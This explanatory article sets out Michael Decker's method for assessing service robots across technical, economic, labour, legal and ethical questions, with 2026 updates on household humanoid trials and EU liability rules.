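# Michael Decker's method for assessing service robots

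## Setting up the assessment: which robot, where and for whom

Michael Decker is professor of technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. *Robots, artificial intelligence and humans* (2023), a report by the German engineering academy acatech on a public talk he gave, also lists him as a head of institute at KIT's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis. Technology assessment studies the intended and unintended consequences of a technology in order to advise policymakers and the public. The field began in the US Congress. According to Decker's Wuppertal lecture *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2022), Congress wanted a firmer check on the executive, kept receiving studies that contradicted one another, and lacked information relevant to its decisions. A 1972 law therefore created the Office of Technology Assessment. Several European parliaments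 later acquired similar bodies, and the one at the German Bundestag belongs to Decker's institute.

Decker has applied this kind of research to service robots, which work partly or fully on their own to provide services to people or equipment, excluding manufacturing. The best outline of the method is *Service robotics* (2011), published in the journal *Poiesis & Praxis* by seven researchers at KIT: Decker, Rüdiger Dillmann, Thomas Dreier, Martin Fischer, Mathias Gutmann, Ingrid Ott and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann. They propose to combine technical, economic, legal, psychological and philosophical questions about a robot, with the human user or worker as the common focus. They call the result an expert-based assessment, meaning that it is written by researchers from chosen disciplines rather than by users or citizens.

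The paper is more a plan than a finished assessment. Decker and colleagues published it as a "Forum" piece, describe its contents as first thoughts, and say the results of the actual study are due in January 2013. The paper covers the definition of the subject and the description of cases in some detail, lists each discipline's questions, and only sketches how to turn the answers into recommendations.

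### The question of replaceability

Decker had been working since the 1990s on whether a robot can and should take over an action that a human now performs. He calls this replaceability. The subtitle of a 1997 text already mentions the replaceability of the human being. A book chapter from 2000 discusses how technology assessment should deal with the prospect of such robots. It opens in an imagined hospital, where a robot at the entrance greets visitors and leads them to the right ward, other robots serve meals and feed patients, and the surgeon sits in a chair like a pilot's and operates with a joystick.

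Christaller, Decker and Gilsbach (2001) then took up the question with five co-authors in *Robotik*, a 280-page study. It has chapters on the technology, on human action, on law and on the health economics of robots in medicine, and ends with recommendations. The study already has much of the 2011 division of labour, although psychology has no chapter of its own and the economics chapter covers only medicine.

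In a Vienna lecture, *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern* ("In competition with robots"), Decker (2017) presents the question as a checklist of technical, economic, legal and ethical replaceability. The fifth entry is only an ellipsis, so the list is open. It does not name psychology, which is a full perspective in the joint paper. Beside the list, Decker gives three German words for what a robot may do to human work, which are to complement, replace or surpass it. Decker and colleagues had used nearly the same trio in 2011, when they asked what should count as successful "support, replacement, or surpassing" of human performance. Replaceability therefore covers more than the word suggests, since a robot may take over one action and leave the rest of the job to a person.

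In the 2022 lecture, Decker keeps the four named kinds of replaceability and gives example robots for each. A vacuum cleaning robot and ARMAR III, a humanoid kitchen helper from KIT, illustrate technical replaceability. For the legal kind he shows software that analyses X-ray images, and for the ethical kind Paro, a robot for "psychological enrichment". The four answers may differ for the same machine. A robot may do a task well but cost more than the person, or do it cheaply where the law requires a human. This is the main reason one discipline cannot carry out the assessment alone.

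### Why robots outside the factory are a separate problem

Industrial robots had been around for decades by 2011. To explain why service robots need an assessment of their own, Decker and colleagues start with the production hall, a confined space that engineers can arrange around the robot and the rules of occupational safety. Companies redesigned whole production processes to suit robots. The robot usually works inside a safety cage, and the people near it are staff.

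Some service robots keep most of these advantages. A milking robot has no cage, but it works in a fairly protected place, and the person who works with it can become something of a robotics expert. Decker and colleagues call this a transition zone. Most services lie beyond it because they take place among people (cleaning a railway station) or directly involve a person (guiding museum visitors, nursing). Laypeople have to interact with these robots after little training, and third parties, who neither operate the robot nor receive its service, cross its path. It is also impossible to rebuild everyday life around a robot the way a company rebuilds a production line.

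Most of the market at the time was in the transition zone. According to the paper, manufacturers had sold 77,000 service robots for commercial use worldwide by the end of 2010. Of these, 30% went to defence, rescue and security, and 25% to agriculture, mainly for milking and harvesting.

The newest figures are very different. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025 alone, in a release of 30 September 2026 that LiveNews.co.nz published as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of these sales, followed by hospitality robots and then cleaning robots. Sales of consumer robots reached almost 34.2 million. For comparison, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the total stock of industrial robots at 5 million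 in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year.

The figures of 77,000 and 250,000 don't show a trend, because the first is a total over many years and the second covers a single year. The Federation's 2026 data come from a sample of 238 suppliers whose composition changes every year, and the Federation strongly discourages comparisons between its reports. It has also changed the category. IFR's *World Robotics* (2025) leaves out military robots and counts medical robots separately, so the 30% share for defence, rescue and security has no counterpart today. Within the 2026 release, where comparison is safer, consumer robots outsold professional ones by more than a hundred to one. The Federation defines consumer robots as those that need no trained operator, so the untrained user, a hard case in 2011, is now by far the most common one, though mostly as the owner of a simple household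 machine.

### First step: defining the robot

Technology assessment normally starts by defining its subject. Decker and colleagues collect definitions from engineers, researchers and industry, and four of these definitions matter most here.

- **VDI 2860**, a German engineering guideline on assembly and handling, defines a robot as a "multifunctional manipulator" that people can program freely and repeatedly. It has at least three independent axes and moves material, parts, tools or special instruments along variable programmed paths to fulfil various tasks.
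- **Christaller and colleagues** define robots as sensorimotor machines that extend the human ability to act. They consist of mechatronic components, sensors and computer-based controls, and differ from other machines in having more degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and more varied and extensive behaviour.
- **Fraunhofer IPA**, an institute for manufacturing engineering, wrote in 1994 that a service robot is a freely programmable mobile device that carries out services partly or fully automatically. Services are activities for people and institutions that do not contribute directly to the industrial manufacture of goods.
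- **The IFR** definition current in 2011 describes a robot that works "semi- or fully autonomously" and whose services benefit people or equipment. Robots that do manufacturing work fall outside it.

Testing these definitions on a few ordinary machines shows where they go wrong. Decker and colleagues test only the Christaller definition this way, using some of these machines, but the test also works on the other definitions.

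A bread maker has mechatronic parts, sensors and a control function. The Christaller definition excludes it only because it is not complex enough, and sets no threshold for complexity. VDI 2860 excludes it more clearly because a bread maker has no manipulator with three axes, and Fraunhofer IPA's wording excludes it because it is not mobile. The Federation's old definition does not settle the case because it begins with "a robot which" and so applies only if one already knows what a robot is. Its present definition fills this gap with the international standard ISO 8373:2021, which defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. A bread maker that only runs through a fixed program would presumably not be autonomous enough to qualify.

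A car is harder to classify than a bread maker. It is far more complex and has every component that Christaller and colleagues name, so by their definition a modern car could count as a robot, as could an aircraft. So could the sensor-equipped aids that help older people live at home, which Decker and colleagues call "hidden robots" but hardly anyone else calls robots. VDI 2860 excludes cars because they are not manipulators, but for the same reason it excludes vacuum cleaning robots, which are clear examples of service robots. Under Fraunhofer IPA's definition, a car with automatic functions is at least a candidate because it is mobile and partly automatic. IFR excludes self-driving passenger vehicles because it assigns them to the automotive industry, which it does not represent, rather than because of how they work. It acknowledges that delivery robots in street traffic face similar challenges.

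The difficulty with the milking robot is the word "service". Economists place agriculture in primary production and services in the tertiary sector, so for them milking is not a service. The IFR nevertheless gives milking robots their own class among professional service robots. It also tells the public that a service robot "does not produce anything", which fits poorly with a machine that fills a milk tank. Fraunhofer IPA's requirement of mobility fits badly too, because the robot stands in the cowshed and the cows come to it. VDI 2860 fits the arm but requires a multifunctional device, and the milking robot has only one task. The Christaller definition easily covers the milking robot, but only because it does not mention services, so it also covers every welding robot.

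The Federation's present scheme comes closest to ordinary usage on these three machines, since it excludes the bread maker and the car but includes the milking robot. It relies on a list of applications and exclusions used to count sales. An assessment that adopted the list would have to drop the car, along with questions about drivers and pedestrians that closely resemble those about other robots in public. Decker and colleagues in effect count every application outside a production hall. That seems the better choice for their purpose, but a category that includes milking robots, cars and toy dinosaurs is too mixed for any single verdict, so most of the work has to be done in the next step.

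### Second step: describing the setting

Researchers at Fraunhofer IPA noted in 1993 that developers would design service robots individually, for a given task in a specific environment. If so, the assessment has to be just as specific. Decker's later lectures use the term "contextual analysis" for studying one robot doing one task in one setting, as opposed to judging service robots in general. The 2011 paper uses three cases to prepare for the assessment.

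Farming is the setting closest to the factory. It uses milking robots, driverless tractors, harvesting machines and weeding robots, and farmers had about 15,000 systems by 2008. A farmer can adapt a cowshed to a robot but cannot adapt the cows, and no engineer can describe a cow completely in technical terms. Staff can be trained thoroughly and even tested at the end, but outsiders also turn up, such as customers at the farm or cyclists on a farm track. Because farmers already use these machines, researchers can study experience rather than expectations. Decker and colleagues point to an online farming forum where people argued over milking robots, "yes or no?"

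Driver assistance includes adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front, and data links between cars and the road. Nearly everyone should be able to drive, so drivers can be given only limited training in robotics. Established rules partly make up for this by requiring a licence, insurance, vehicle inspection and reading the manual. Drivers encounter pedestrians and cyclists everywhere.

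The paper states two purposes, safety and smoother traffic, and gives figures for safety. Ignoring the right of way, driving at an inappropriate speed and keeping too little distance together account for about 40% of road accidents with injuries. In a Bosch analysis of rear-end collisions with injuries, half of the drivers braked too weakly, 30% never braked and the other 20% braked too late. These figures on human error show how much room there is for improvement, but not how many accidents an assistance system would prevent. The paper says only that such technology could "possibly" reduce collisions.

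Private homes differ most from the factory, and Decker and colleagues discuss them at the greatest length. The robot enters a flat that nobody has arranged for it and may have to perform several different tasks. Its user may be a child or a sick person who cannot read a manual or keep to service intervals. Older people in need of care may be unable to instruct it properly or may overestimate what it can do. The robot has to do most of the adapting itself, or with the help of internet services, so that laypeople can manage the setup.

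The household robots in this group differ a good deal. Pleo is a toy dinosaur with about 14 sensors under its skin that displays hunger and tiredness and changes with the way its owner treats it. PaPeRo, from Japan, is a sort of mobile baby monitor that recognises faces and voices and plays quizzes. The vacuum cleaning robot replaces the person who used to push the vacuum cleaner, whereas ARMAR 3 is meant to work beside people in the kitchen, fetch cups, load the dishwasher and learn by watching a demonstration.

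Decker and colleagues sort the cases by four features.

| | Farming | Driver assistance | Private homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User training** | Thorough, possibly with an examination | Driving licence, little robotics training | Limited; for some users hardly any |
| **Space** | Private, but outsiders have access | Public roads | Private |
| **Use** | Business | Business and private | Private |
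| **User's abilities** | No special limits assumed | No special limits assumed | Possibly reduced by age or illness |

Training and the presence of strangers have also proved useful for classifying robots outside technology assessment. The IFR now separates consumer from professional robots by whether the operator needs training. It also divides transport robots by whether untrained members of the public can cross their path. If they can, the robot has to anticipate unsafe behaviour.

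The table has gaps, however. None of the three cases covers defence, rescue and security, the largest group in the paper's own sales figures, and the paper mentions rescue robots only in a passage on a research competition. A care home does not fit any column either, because it is both a business and a private home. Its staff can be trained, but its residents may have dementia, so the entry under "user's abilities" depends on whether the user is the nurse or the resident.

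### Who acts and who is acted on

Decker and colleagues partly answer this in their common focus. The user or worker may be the subject of the action, who acts by means of the robot and together with it. Or the person may become a "pure object" of the robotic system; their example is a patient in a hospital. A farmer who runs a weeding robot is plainly a subject. In the care home, the nurse may act through a lifting robot while it lifts the resident, so a description of the setting has to include both people and their roles.

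The roles can also change during use. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control acts through the car, but on the same journey the driver may become the one being observed. In his 2017 lecture, Decker raised the case of a car that assesses whether its driver is fit to drive, and left open what should happen next.

Having one person at the centre keeps the disciplines on the same subject. The engineer asks whether someone can operate the robot and the lawyer asks who pays for the damage, but both start from the same driver or patient. This approach works badly for some of the people affected. The cyclist on the farm track neither uses the robot nor works with it, and is considered only as a third party. Workers whom a robot displaces also fit poorly. A nurse whom the hospital no longer hires because of a lifting robot is not at the centre of the assessment, as a nurse who works with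 the robot would be, although the question of replaceability directly concerns her. The assessment considers her only when it reaches the economic question of which jobs robots replace and which new ones they create.

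## Technical, economic and work questions

After the assessors have described the robot, its task and its setting, researchers from each discipline ask their own questions. Engineers ask whether the robot can do the job, economists ask who pays and who gains, and psychologists ask which parts of the job should stay with people. The answers depend on each other. For example, an economist can compare the cost of a robot with the cost of a nurse only if both do the same job equally well, which depends partly on the technology and partly on what the job is.

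### A checklist for a clean floor

Decker and colleagues compare the technical test to a checklist for one particular service. A robot that meets every item has succeeded in technical terms. For vacuum cleaning, the floor must be clean and the robot must not have damaged the furniture, made too much noise or taken an unreasonable time. The list ends with "etc.", so an assessor can add to it.

Anyone can check for dirt and scratches by looking. Noise and time need a threshold, which depends on the setting, since a robot quiet enough for an empty office may be too loud for a hospital ward at night. A home robot must also cope with an unfamiliar flat, which the authors treat mainly as a problem of learning, by trial and error or by imitating a person.

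Friendliness and helpfulness are harder to put on the list. Decker and colleagues count them as part of a successful care service, but leave open whether establishing that the service succeeded takes a long dialogue between provider and receiver. One difficulty is that friendliness exists only during the encounter and depends on how the other person takes it, whereas an inspector can look at a floor after the robot has left.

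Fischer (2012), in *Interdisciplinary technology assessment of service robots*, gives the example of a robot that feeds a disabled person. If the service consists only of getting food to the person, it may not matter whether a robot or a human does it. But the client may also expect the helper to understand them, or to notice an acute health problem. Even the speed of a robot arm is hard to specify, because the same movement may frighten some clients and not others. Fischer cites five criteria that other researchers proposed for the relationship between a person and a robot: trust, perceived sociability, social presence, enjoyment and the intention to keep using it. These provide a rough checklist for friendliness, but an assessor can fill it in only by asking users, and a user may well enjoy the company of a robot that fails to notice an acute health problem.

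### What household robots can do in 2026

In September 2026 the US company Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure's chief executive asked whether a humanoid could "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work" (Adcock, 2026), which is close to the basic requirement of 2011. The robot ran on Helix 2.5, a neural network that Figure had first trained on a large dataset on how people move and handle objects.

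Figure graded the robot with a strict checklist, according to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold the towels completely and place them in a basket, and pull the bedding flat and up to the top third of the bed. Partial results received no credit, and a single safety intervention by a human counted as failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿 (ifanr), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version with the same training on the three tasks, but without the earlier training on human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) gives success rates of 67% for making the bed and 40% for tidying toys.

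This is a large advance on the robots of 2011. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, but the homes and objects were new to it. The result therefore supports a claim about three chores in unfamiliar homes, but not yet about housework in general.

The criteria Tencent Technology lists also set no limit on time or noise. 智东西 (Zhidongxi) notes in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026) that the robot in Figure's video took more than five minutes to fold four towels, though it tidied a living room in about a minute and a half. Five minutes is slow for a hotel laundry but may be fine in a flat whose owner is at work.

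Other robots do more varied chores, but only in demonstrations. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, including opening doors and hanging up clothes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes the SeeLight S1, which served breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes. The first 100 S1 robots have entered household testing. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, but assessing the robot requires knowing how often it fails.

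NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X, is the most awkward case for the checklist. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota*, Mielnik (2026) expected human operators to steer it at first. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра [Computerra], 2026) reports that in October it was on sale and still worked under an operator in a virtual reality headset. Such a robot may meet every item on the checklist, leaving the floor clean and the furniture intact, even though a person did much of the work remotely. To assess replaceability, the checklist should also include how much of the task the robot does without a human operator.

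### Who pays, who gains and which jobs change

The first economic problem is that robots need standardised tasks, but services are hard to standardise. Decker and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the nature of services. Customers can judge the quality of a service only when they use it, production and consumption happen at the same time, and nobody can store or resell a service. Because provider and customer deal with each other directly, no two performances are quite alike.

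The provider can make the service more uniform, for example with identical rooms and fixed mealtimes, which puts part of the burden on customers, or the developer can build a robot that copes with variety. Helix 2.5 is an attempt at the second option, but only for variety in rooms and objects, since none of its three chores involves dealing with a client. According to *RDT2*, a 2026 paper on a general-purpose robot model, most robots work well only in the settings and on the hardware they were trained on, which makes it costly to adapt them to new homes.

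Adaptation costs are prominent among the 2011 questions. These are the costs, beyond the robot itself, of changing its surroundings and employing qualified staff to operate it. Decker and colleagues ask whether those who bear the costs also receive the revenues. Suppose a care home pays for wider doors and training, but the main benefit is fewer back injuries, which helps the nurses and their health insurer. The home then has little reason to buy the robot, even if the total benefits exceed the total costs. Decker and colleagues also ask what motivates developers and buyers, such as a shortage of nurses or expected profit, and whether some countries will become lead markets.

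Ingrid Ott, the economist among the seven authors, tries to forecast the effects on the labour market in *Service robotics: an emergent technology field at the interface between industry and services* (2012). She considers it reasonable to assume that service robots will create more jobs than they destroy and that the remaining jobs will demand more skill.

Ott distinguishes between developing robots, which creates highly qualified jobs, and using them, where the effect depends on whether the robot replaces workers or complements them. A milking robot replaces low-skilled labour, whereas a surgical robot assists a highly skilled surgeon. Where robots complement people, Ott expects positive effects at every level of qualification. Such robots make new services possible, relieve workers of exhausting tasks, leave more time for the actual service and may raise the standing of an occupation.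 An ageing population adds demand for care that existing staff cannot meet.

Sales figures from the time partly support this. In 2011 medical robots made up only 6% of the professional service robots sold but brought in 43% of the revenue, so much of the money went to machines that assist skilled staff. The net gain in jobs that Ott expects is plausible, but she does not estimate how many jobs would appear or disappear. She also points out that official statistics had no category for service robotics, which made its economic importance hard to measure. A net gain would also not help a milker who cannot become a robot technician.

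### The cheapest degree of automation

In *Service Robotics and Human Labor*, Decker, Fischer and Ott (2016) use a simple cost model to analyse the substitution of robots for people. They assume that people and robots are perfect substitutes, so either can produce the same output of the same quality, alone or in any mixture. The degree of automation, here called d, runs from 0 (people do everything) to 1 (robots do everything). As d rises, labour costs fall and robot costs rise, and a firm chooses the d that minimises their sum.

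The authors draw the curves without giving formulas, so the following numbers are invented. Let labour cost 100(1−d)² and robots 60d². The squares mean that each further step of automation saves less labour and costs more than the one before. The total is

C(d) = 100(1−d)² + 60d².

The total cost is lowest where its slope, −200(1−d) + 120d, equals zero. This gives 320d = 200, or d = 0.625, and a total cost of 37.5. Using only people would cost 100, and using only robots would cost 60. As the authors note in a footnote, the point where the two cost curves cross is usually not the cheapest, and here they cross at about d = 0.56.

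| Invented example | Labour cost | Robot cost | Cheapest d | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100(1−d)² | 60d² | 0.625 | 37.5 |
| Cheaper robots | 100(1−d)² | 40d² | 0.71 | 28.6 |
| More expensive labour | 150(1−d)² | 60d² | 0.71 | 42.9 |

Cheaper robots and higher wages increase automation by the same amount here. Cheaper robots do so by lowering the cost of providing the service, while higher wages lead the firm to automate to limit the effect of a rising wage bill.

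The model cannot represent cooperation between people and robots, as its authors point out. It adds the cost of human work to the cost of robot work and assumes that neither affects the other's productivity. It therefore cannot account for a lifting robot that lets one nurse do what used to take two. The assumption that people and robots deliver identical quality is equally strong. It suits car manufacturing, because a buyer cannot tell whether a person or a robot welded the car. But customers usually meet whoever performs a service, so friendliness, which was hard to put on the technical checklist, is also a problem for the economic analysis.

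### Robots and three levels of skill

To allow for cooperation, Decker, Fischer and Ott use a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. The inputs in their function are robots (R) and workers with low (L), medium (M) and high (H) skills.

Y = A · H^α · [a{bR^θ + (1−b)L^θ}^(ρ/θ) + (1−a)M^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

In the equation, the curly brackets combine robots and low-skilled labour. The square brackets combine this bundle with medium-skilled labour, and the result is multiplied by a term for highly skilled labour. Y is output, A is general productivity, a and b are weights, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines the contribution of highly skilled workers. The authors treat these workers as complementary to all other inputs.

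The exponent θ determines how easily robots and low-skilled workers can replace each other. For this kind of function, their elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−θ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of robots to workers when their relative price changes by one percent.

- With **θ = 0.5** the elasticity is 2. If robots become 1% cheaper relative to low-skilled labour, firms use about 2% more robots per worker. The two are substitutes.
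- With **θ = −1** the elasticity is 0.5, and the same fall in price raises the ratio by only about 0.5%. The two are complements, because robots are of little use without more workers beside them.

As θ approaches 1, the elasticity grows without limit and the inputs become perfect substitutes, as in the cost model. The exponent ρ governs substitution between medium-skilled workers and the bundle in the same way. One formula can therefore describe a robot that replaces some workers and makes others more productive.

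The formula remains an illustration because the paper does not estimate θ, ρ or any other value for a real service. Without these values, the formula is compatible with almost any outcome. The elasticity also describes the ratio of robots to workers rather than the number of jobs. If cheaper robots allow care homes to take in more residents, employment may grow even while the number of robots per worker rises. Employment may also fall, and the paper mentions a case in which people work so efficiently with robots that half the jobs in a service disappear. This weakens Ott's earlier argument, since complementarity protects jobs only if demand for the service grows enough.

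#### Who comes under pressure

In 2012, Ott expected robots to replace mainly low-skilled workers. In the joint paper, she and her co-authors consider it more likely that people with a medium level of education will come under some pressure, because simple services are so cheap that a robot can hardly compete. In the cost model, a low wage also means a low degree of automation. Fischer had made the same point about care, where low pay gave employers little reason to buy robots.

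The production function seems to conflict with this conclusion because it places robots in a bundle with low-skilled workers. It can still describe the expected outcome if ρ is larger than θ, since additional robots then raise the productivity of low-skilled workers relative to that of medium-skilled ones. The authors do not say whether they believe ρ is larger than θ.

Part of their reasoning no longer fits the market. They thought service robots were unlikely to gain market share in low-skilled services, but transport, hospitality and cleaning robots led sales of professional service robots in 2025, and all three fields contain many low-paid jobs. Hart reports that the company Gatsby has offered cleaning by humanoid robots in San Francisco since May 2026 for $150 per apartment. Prices have also fallen. NEO's monthly fee would pay for about 33 hours of human work at an assumed wage of $15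 an hour. A robot that did more work than that each month by itself would be cheaper than even a low-paid worker, but NEO still needs a paid operator.

We can't tell from sales who lost work, however, because a robot may fill a vacancy or do a job nobody did before. Humanoids in particular are too rare to have had much effect. By Hart's account, the IFR counted only about 7,000 in industrial and professional service use in 2025. Low wages have evidently not kept robots out of simple services, but that doesn't establish whether low-skilled or medium-skilled workers are harmed. Establishing this would require data on staffing and pay by skill level in workplaces with robots and in similar ones without them. Neither Ott's paper nor the joint one has such data.

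### Which work is left for people

Even if the cheapest degree of automation is 0.625, that figure does not show which tasks make up the 37.5% left to people. They may be the interesting decisions or just the tasks the robot cannot do.

Fischer, who studies work and vocational education, gives an example from the early days of industrial robots. A robot could insert screws but not tighten them, so people were left with the extremely monotonous job of tightening screws all day. Decker and colleagues had warned in 2011 that people might be left with only such residual tasks, in private life as well as at work. Fischer adds that once developers have settled the division of tasks, it is almost impossible to reverse. The assessment therefore has to deal with it early.

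He looks at the division from three perspectives. The **organisation of work** covers pay, staffing, hierarchy, legal duties and what clients expect. The **task perspective** covers who does what and who decides. The **information technology perspective** covers the hardware and software that make the division possible. None of them simply determines the others. A care home may look for robots because it is short of nurses, but a new sensor may equally lead to a use nobody had planned. The feeding robot involves all three perspectives. It needs speech recognition (technology) so that the client can direct the meal (task), and the carer in the household should be able to teach it new actions without calling a programmer (organisation).

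To decide which tasks a robot should take, Fischer recommends contrastive task analysis, which the psychologist Walter Volpert proposed in the 1980s. The analyst compares what people and machines each do well, then designs the machine to fill the gaps rather than copy the worker. Robots are good at precise operations that can be standardised to some degree but still vary. A simpler machine is better for a task that never varies, which is why people wash dishes in a dishwasher. Fischer expects robots to fail at tasks that cannot be standardised at all, such as responding to a small child. The promising cases are in between, such as heavy lifting, night work and things that old or ill people can no longer do for themselves. This narrows the economists' tension over standardisation to a range of suitable tasks, which has widened since 2012, as the bed-making robot shows.

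Fischer calls this principle complementarity, but he uses the term slightly differently from the economists. For them, a robot is complementary if it makes a person's work more productive. Fischer wants robots to take over what people cannot do, or can do only with difficulty, and to leave the thinking to people. A scheduling system that sets the order of a nurse's room visits might make her more productive without being complementary in Fischer's sense.

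Decisions matter most because of what Decker, Fischer and Ott call the automation paradox. While everything runs normally, the robot makes the decisions and the worker has the tedious job of monitoring it. When something goes wrong, the worker must suddenly make a difficult decision, and may have lost the skill to make it. For example, a nurse who has watched a robot hand out medicine for two years without a mistake is poorly prepared when it stops in front of the wrong patient.

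The paradox also affects safety. Fischer insists that staff or clients must be able to stop and overrule a robot at any time, because he argues that it cannot reflect on what it is doing. It may distinguish drinks from detergent, but it does not think that it could poison someone. His account of machine reasoning fits the rule-based and statistical systems of 2012 better than today's neural networks. Even without that account, a robot that fails in 44% of trials needs someone who can step in. But the right to overrule a robot does little good if the person no longer knows when to use it. NEO's operators stay in practice as long as they steer the robot themselves. If it becomes more autonomous and they only watch it, they will be in the same position as the nurse.

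## Legal and ethical questions

If a robot brings medicine to the wrong patient and the nurse does not step in, the patient may take it. Lawyers ask who is legally responsible for the harm and what the state should have required beforehand. Philosophers ask whether the hospital should give a robot this task at all, even if it never makes a mistake.

### Preventing harm and paying for it

Decker and colleagues divide the legal questions into public law and civil law. Public law governs the relationship between the state and its citizens. It restricts activities that conflict with the rights of others or the common good, for example by requiring a permit or a test before anyone uses a machine. Civil law governs relations between citizens, and for robots it mainly determines who pays for damage.

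Public law has to rely on forecasts. In 2011 nobody knew where people would accept robots or how much harm they would do, so a new rule might prove unnecessary or come too late. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, the two lawyers among the seven authors, discussed this further in *Legal aspects of service robotics* (2012). They point out that doing nothing also has effects, because it leaves the decision to private parties.

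In civil law the main choice is between strict and fault-based liability. Under strict liability, whoever engages in a risky activity pays for the damage even if they did nothing wrong. Under fault-based liability, a person pays only if they acted carelessly or on purpose. Decker and colleagues ask whether robots belong with genetic engineering and nuclear power, for which the law has strict and far-reaching rules. Liability that is too strict makes developing robots unprofitable, while liability that is too weak makes people more sceptical with every robot that breaks down, which also hurts the makers.

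Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann favour a milder regime for most service robots. They expect these robots to cause fairly little damage compared with genetically modified plants or nanoparticles, and think one can mostly foresee who might get hurt. Networked robots are the exception, because one faulty component in a driver assistance system could cause a catastrophe. They conclude that liability should include a principle of fault rather than be purely strict, perhaps with compulsory insurance for damage to third parties.

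A court can find an owner careless only if it knows what a careful owner would have done, and there are no established customs for using a new machine. The lawyers Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann therefore want basic safety rules that operators must follow in homes and in public spaces. Such rules would prevent some accidents and help courts decide who was at fault in others. The lawyers do not draft any rules, but they compare the task to setting standards in other fast-moving fields.

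### A learning robot injures a visitor

Suppose an older woman owns a robot that fetches drinks in her flat. A care service set it up and maintains it. Over several weeks the robot learns to take corners faster, and then it knocks over a neighbour, who breaks her wrist. The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved.

The 2001 study by Christaller and colleagues contains a recommendation for such cases, which would work out roughly as follows.

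- The **owner** pays only if she or someone assisting her was at fault, for example by neglecting maintenance. But the burden of proof is reversed, so she has to show that she was careful. The study's reason is that the owner should share responsibility for a machine that outsiders cannot see through.
- The **maker** is responsible for faults in design, manufacture and instructions. A manual that does not warn about the robot getting faster could be such a fault.
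- The **operator**, here the care service, answers for its own carelessness. It might have ignored a complaint about the robot's speed. If an employee was steering the robot remotely, as with NEO, the case is simpler, because the law already makes employers liable for their employees' conduct.

The study also advises courts to make claims easier within existing law and proposes insurance modelled on ordinary liability insurance. The three roles may be hard to tell apart in practice. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann ask whether the law should attribute the robot's use to the person it serves, the person who started it up, or a health insurer that paid for it.

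The most difficult case is when everybody was careful but the robot still learned something nobody expected. If liability depends on fault alone, the neighbour may have to bear the loss herself. Compulsory liability insurance would not necessarily help her, since it normally pays only when the insured person is liable.

One way to narrow this gap is to control how the robot learns. In his 2017 lecture, Decker used the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Professionals first took its winning moves for mistakes, and Decker asked where people would accept such surprises. He suggested that a robot could learn only in the laboratory, or that it could learn during use but apply the results only after technicians had checked them at the next service. In the second case, someone would have approved the faster cornering and could answer for it. The drawback is that the robot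 would adapt slowly, while an unfamiliar home requires fast adaptation.

Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann look beyond accidents to what they call the robot's life cycle, which runs from design to disposal. When a patient dies, the care robot still stores what it learned about her habits. The two lawyers ask who may use this knowledge if public health insurance paid for the service, and whether anyone may transfer it to another robot. They also ask whether the state may make people use robots, which matters for the patient's right to refuse one.

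### EU rules at the end of 2026

EU law now deals with the difficult case mainly by holding the manufacturer liable. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that still controls the software, for instance through updates, cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

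The neighbour would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect is likely, and the court then presumes it. The 2001 study also proposed making proof easier, but in claims against the owner rather than the maker. National law still largely governs the liability of the owner and the care service, and German law generally requires fault.

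Two other laws aim to prevent accidents. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, will require makers to consider in their risk assessment how a machine's behaviour may change after it is sold. Certain safety components that learn will also need an independent check. The regulation exempts many household appliances that fall under other EU safety rules. The AI Act of 2024 includes duties such as risk management and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but these do not apply yet. Together, the two laws contain a good part of the basic safety rules that Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann asked for, although most of the new duties fall on makers, not the operators they had in mind.

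### Could the robot itself be liable?

Decker and colleagues raised the possibility of a robot having a legal "liability" of its own. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann compare this to a company, which the law treats as a person although it acts only through people. A robot could similarly become an "electric person". They still see a problem with networks, because when several machines negotiate a result, no single machine is responsible for all of it.

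In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons". The Commission never proposed this, and in 2020 the Parliament called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault by a human or a company, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

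There is also the practical objection that a robot owns nothing, so somebody would have to pay into a fund or insurance policy on its behalf. That person could insure their own liability instead.

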